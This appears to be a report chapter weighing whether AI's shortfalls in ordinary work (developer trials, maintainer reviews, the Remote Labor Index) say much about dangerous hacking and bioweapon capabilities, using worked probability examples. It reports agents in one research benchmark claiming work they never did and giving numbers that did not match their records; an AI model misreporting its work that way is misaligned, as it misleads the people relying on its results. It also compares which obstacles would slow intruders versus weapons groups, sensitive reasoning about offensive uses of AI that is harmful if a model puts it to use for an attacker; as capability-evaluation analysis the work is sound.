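Few people will watch a model attack a simulated network, but many use AI at work. When it disappoints them there, they may conclude that warnings about hacking and weapons are exaggerated too. Under the four-step argument, such disappointments are weak evidence. How weak depends on why AI falls short in ordinary work, because some of the reasons would hinder an attacker just as much and others wouldn't hinder one at all.

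### Two trials with experienced programmers

The best-known disappointing result comes from a randomized trial by METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

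S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their work took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI instead increased the time by an estimated 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, and the programmers would believe it had taken about 1 hour 36 minutes.

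Becker and colleagues found support for five of 21 possible explanations. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it could help them little. The projects also averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they reported that it didn't use the unwritten knowledge that regular contributors share. Someone new to a small project might well have saved time with AI.

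METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). AI probably saved time by then, though neither result is statistically significant.

METR itself considers these figures unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) supports this. It estimates a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks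 where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time, suggesting that they could tell, at least roughly, which tasks AI would speed up most.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

When SWE-bench Verified was most popular, it was not yet known whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passed it. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

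Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their past decisions. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower on average than the automatic ones. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

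Some of those changes ignored the project's style standards, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. METR found a similar gap when it counted every change that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so fussiness about style alone doesn't explain the gap.

METR doesn't regard this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises the code after a review. Similarly, OpenAI says that the bug reports used in coding benchmarks come from long exchanges between contributors, so the written description may lack things that a person would have learned by asking.

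### Much more code, slightly more software

Faster programming doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a programmer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

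Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with human bottlenecks. More code is of little use if nobody has time to review it, combine it with the rest and prepare it for users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that comes after it, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows what this implies:

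Y = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, X is the amount of code, and H is human effort on everything after the coding. All three start at 1. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because H hasn't changed.

Even the extra releases may not have helped users much. In four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although most of the marketplaces gained more new apps. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, which could account for much of the benefit.

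Other estimates of the effect on coding itself are far smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised programmers' code output by 3.6%. Differences in the programmers and tools studied may explain part of the gap between this figure and 180%.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on other kinds of work, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took a human 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

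In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. The agents often could not check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building from several angles or playing through a game.

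In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, set to high effort, scored 41.3%. The best result had risen from about six projects to nearly a hundred in thirteen months. Most of the projects are private, so memorized answers can't explain much of the rise. But a developer now advertises the score, so freelance work is now a targeted ability, and training on similar projects could have inflated the result somewhat.

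Anyone who decided in October 2025 that AI was nearly useless for such work had good evidence about that month's models, but was badly wrong about those of the following year. A pass-or-fail score close to zero can hide a lot of progress, and there were already signs of this at the time. Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare the agents' submissions with each other, and newer models generally did better, even though almost all the submissions failed.

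Slow organizations can't have caused the low scores of 2025, since the index excludes projects that require teamwork or contact with a client. The agents did the work badly, and the gap shrank as they got better at it. But the gap between commits and releases has some causes outside the models, so it could stay wide however good they become.

### Which of the causes would hinder an attacker?

An attacker may be a criminal breaking into computers or a group trying to make a biological weapon. Their work differs so much that a problem that causes poor results in ordinary work can affect one but not the other.

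| Cause of the gap in ordinary work | Effect on an intruder | Effect on a weapons project |
|---|---|---|
| Score inflation | None, unless hacking scores are inflated too | None, unless biology scores are inflated too |
| Goals that are hard to check | Small | Large |
| Missing context | Moderate | Large for novices |
| Unreliability over long tasks | Small if failures go unnoticed | Large |
| Human review | None | None, but mistakes go uncaught |
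| Slow organizations | Small | Small for a private group, larger for a state |

**Score inflation** probably adds only a few points to the leading models' scores. Those points don't reflect ability, so neither a worker nor an attacker can use them.

**Hard-to-check goals** are a bigger problem for an architect than for an intruder. An architect has to judge whether a client will like a house, while an intruder can see whether an exploit opened the system. The maintainers' objections to untidy code would not matter to an intruder. Some of an intruder's goals are hard to check, such as staying unnoticed or working out which stolen files are valuable. The problem is much worse for a weapons project, because each laboratory test is slow and nobody can safely try out the finished product.

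**Missing context** hindered the programmers in METR's first trial, and it would also hinder an intruder in an unfamiliar network, who can't ask the staff how it works. But the intruder needs to find only one way in, whereas a contributor has to avoid breaking anything the project's other code depends on. Someone attacking open-source software can also read all the code beforehand. Novices in biology are worse off because they may not know what to tell the model. This was part of the problem when beginners in the laboratory trial chose their pieces of DNA.

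**Unreliability** has very different costs. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

average cost of one success = c / p

A freelancer whose work satisfied only 2.5% of clients would soon run out of them, but the same success rate could be enough for an intruder whose failures don't alert anyone. At $50 per attempt, about the cost of the fastest takeover in AISI's newer simulated network, a successful break-in would cost $2,000 on average, which is cheap for a criminal. If a laboratory attempt takes eight weeks and works 5% of the time, success would take an average of 160 weeks, or about three years. A group that learns from its mistakes could be faster, but every failure still uses up materials and gives others another chance to notice.

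Human review slows legitimate work but also improves it. A hacker loses little by skipping it, because a failed exploit is obvious. But a weapons group with no expert to check the model's advice may spend months following a mistake.

The approvals, regulations and budgets that slow organizations down don't delay criminals much, but criminals have human bottlenecks too. If somebody still has to negotiate each ransom and launder the money, AI that makes break-ins ten times as common will not make the gangs ten times as rich, for the same reason that 180% more commits produced 30% more releases. But an attacker who only wants to destroy data or shut down a hospital can skip those steps, and in AISI's simulations the model carried out the entire attack without help.

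Unlike ordinary workers, attackers may face a target that is trying hard to stop them. Studies of ordinary work can't measure the resulting loss in performance, and AISI's simulations left it out because nobody defended the network. For well-protected targets, this loss could be larger than all the others.

Disappointing results in office work are therefore weaker evidence about hacking than about weapons. Most of the problems that limit AI in ordinary work are smaller or absent for an intruder working offline, while a weapons project faces several of them and also requires manual skill.

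### How far should a disappointing result move a belief?

An invented example shows what "weak evidence" means in the argument's fourth step. Dangerous capabilities count as overrated here if attackers would get much less out of a model than its scores on dangerous-capability tests suggest. Someone who is undecided gives this a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. In the example, a large gap in ordinary work has a probability of 0.8 if dangerous capabilities are overrated and 0.6 if they aren't. By the same rule as for a passed or failed test, the new odds are 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 57%. The increase is small because human review and slow organizations would probably produce a gap in ordinary work either way.

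People who disagree about the inference mostly disagree about the second probability, set here at 0.6. Someone might put it at 0.3 if they think that AI falls short in offices mainly because it is unreliable, and that unreliability would ruin an attack too. The same gap would then raise their belief that dangerous capabilities are overrated to 73%.

Four independent disappointing findings of this strength would raise the belief from 50% to 76%. But METR's first trial, its study of maintainers and the GitHub study all concern programming, and their results share causes such as missing context and the need for human review. Each study therefore adds less evidence once another has been taken into account.

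The two probabilities differ more when the evidence comes from conditions like an attacker's. The numbers below are again invented:

| Observation | Probability if overrated | Probability if not | Belief afterwards, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap in ordinary work | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| No large gap in ordinary work | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Large gap even in work that is easy to check and retry | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
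| Models that pass hacking tests fail against defended networks | 0.7 | 0.1 | 88% |

A large gap between benchmark scores and real results in easily checked work would be more informative, because vague goals and fussy reviewers could not explain it. Failure against defended networks would be even more informative, because breaking into them is the dangerous ability itself.

For the same reason, results in ordinary work matter less where someone has tested the dangerous capability directly. Once a model has taken over a simulated network in all 12 attempts, the quality of its floor plans is almost irrelevant to whether it can hack. Direct tests of long-term persuasion are scarce, so ordinary work has more influence on beliefs about it, but it isn't better evidence there.

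### The view that institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI's effects will arrive slowly. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, rather than to a separate species. It argues that safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes are serious, citing as one example a sepsis-prediction tool that did far worse in hospitals than its developer's tests had suggested.

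Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out a newer version in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces a research organization called STABL. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect people and organizations to determine how fast society changes. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them.

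They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. In one experiment, they gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article from Nature Portfolio, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing credits per question. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the system's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. It ran hundreds of experiments competently, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing power unused. Some experts blame the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and Kapoor's team is still improving it.

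Other tests from autumn 2026 also show AI struggling with research. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine leading agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on problems set by scientists at US national laboratories. None met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. A fabricated result like that could badly mislead a weapons group without expertise, but it wouldn't fool a hacker for long, because the hacker can check whether they have access to the system.

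AI models can do poorly on work that is easy to check, not just on open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The benefit of such a technique is easy to measure, yet the models' best attempts achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement. Code is also usually among the easier things to check, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model), while they finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

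Conversely, AI can do well at fairly open-ended work, such as designing a study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models' designs for political science studies were better than those in a leading scholar's published work, though the models mostly failed to choose better questions. Needing a new idea may therefore hinder AI at least as much as lacking a clear way to check the work.

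The best argument that dangerous capabilities are overrated is that the worst harms require more than one skill. An attack on a whole country might take months of planning, people who can keep a secret, choices between uncertain options, and a way past the institutions trying to prevent it. A model that does well on short tasks could be bad at all of this, and its poor results in open-ended research would then be relevant evidence. The argument is strong for new kinds of weapons, which require original research, but weak for break-ins that use known methods. Criminals also won't be held back by the caution that keeps hospitals from using a tool they doubt.

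Kapoor and colleagues don't conclude that people can ignore the dangers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense. Citing them to show that dangerous capabilities are overrated leaves out this part of their argument.

### The view that dangers can arrive unannounced

Those who hold the opposing view point out that companies have little reason to advertise progress on dangerous abilities. The public hears about each new record in mathematics, but it may hear about a dangerous ability that developers didn't target only after someone runs a difficult test or carries out an attack. Modest improvements at each step of an attack can also suddenly produce finished attacks, as in AISI's first simulated attack.

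The best evidence that dangerous capabilities can be underrated is the jump in exploit writing with Claude Mythos Preview, which public tests were too easy to show. The biology experts surveyed in 2025 were also slow to notice what o3 could already do. The Remote Labor Index shows that ordinary abilities, too, can go from almost nothing to useful in about a year.

"Unannounced" is a little too strong for hacking, though. AISI's estimates already showed rapid growth before Mythos Preview, so people who followed hacking tests saw a jump above an already steep trend. Only people judging from office work, or from the disappointing security tools of early 2025, had no warning. The case is therefore a better argument for testing dangerous abilities directly than for expecting them to appear without warning. No comparable case exists yet in a field with slow feedback, such as laboratory biology.

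*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it isn't evidence about AI. Frightening predictions also attract people for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

### Could any result count against the argument?

A critic can object that the argument for dangerous capabilities is unfalsifiable if its defenders explain away every disappointing result. When AI fails at freelance work, they blame missing context, and when it fails a hacking test, they blame poor elicitation. When it passes, they count the pass as proof of danger. Each excuse may be reasonable by itself, but someone who always has one will believe in the danger whatever the results are.

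Probability theory doesn't allow this. In the invented example, the undecided person expects a large gap in ordinary work with a probability of 0.7, halfway between 0.8 and 0.6. A large gap would move the belief that dangers are overrated to 57%, and its absence would move it to 33%. Averaged over the two possibilities,

0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × 33% ≈ 50%

which is where the person started. It always works out this way, because if both outcomes moved the belief in the same direction, the person should have moved it before looking. Defenders who give no weight at all to the gap between commits and releases therefore can't treat its closing as a sign of danger. The same goes for the rise to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

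The defenders' best answer is that they claim only that gaps in ordinary work are a poor guide to gaps in dangerous work, not that every model is dangerous. Researchers could test this by taking a dozen or more models and measuring how far each one's results on real projects fall short of its coding benchmarks, and how far its results against defended networks fall short of its hacking tests. If the models with the largest shortfalls on real projects also have the largest shortfalls against defended networks, ordinary results are informative and the fourth step is wrong. The models would need to be similar in general capability, or the comparison might show only that newer models are better at everything.

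Defenders could also accept a test that uses only ordinary work. They could name in advance some jobs in which software can check the result, failed attempts do little harm and nobody reviews the style, such as making a program run faster without changing what it does. If their argument is right, AI should do only slightly worse on these jobs than on benchmarks. If the gap were as large as it is for vaguer work, they would have to give up the claim that an intruder's advantages matter much.

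There should also be a limit to blaming a model's failures on poor elicitation. People who claim the model has a dangerous capability could agree with a critic on what kind of attacker to consider, and on the budget, tools and amount of retraining available to that attacker. If the model fails under those conditions, and doubling the budget doesn't help, they would accept the failure for that attacker and that model. Another team could still find a better method later, but it would have to show that the method works before anyone could use it to dispute the result.

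Critics also need to say in advance what result would change their minds, because any success can be dismissed by calling the test unrealistic. Those who dismiss AISI's results because nobody was guarding the networks, for example, could say how often a model would have to beat an alert security team.
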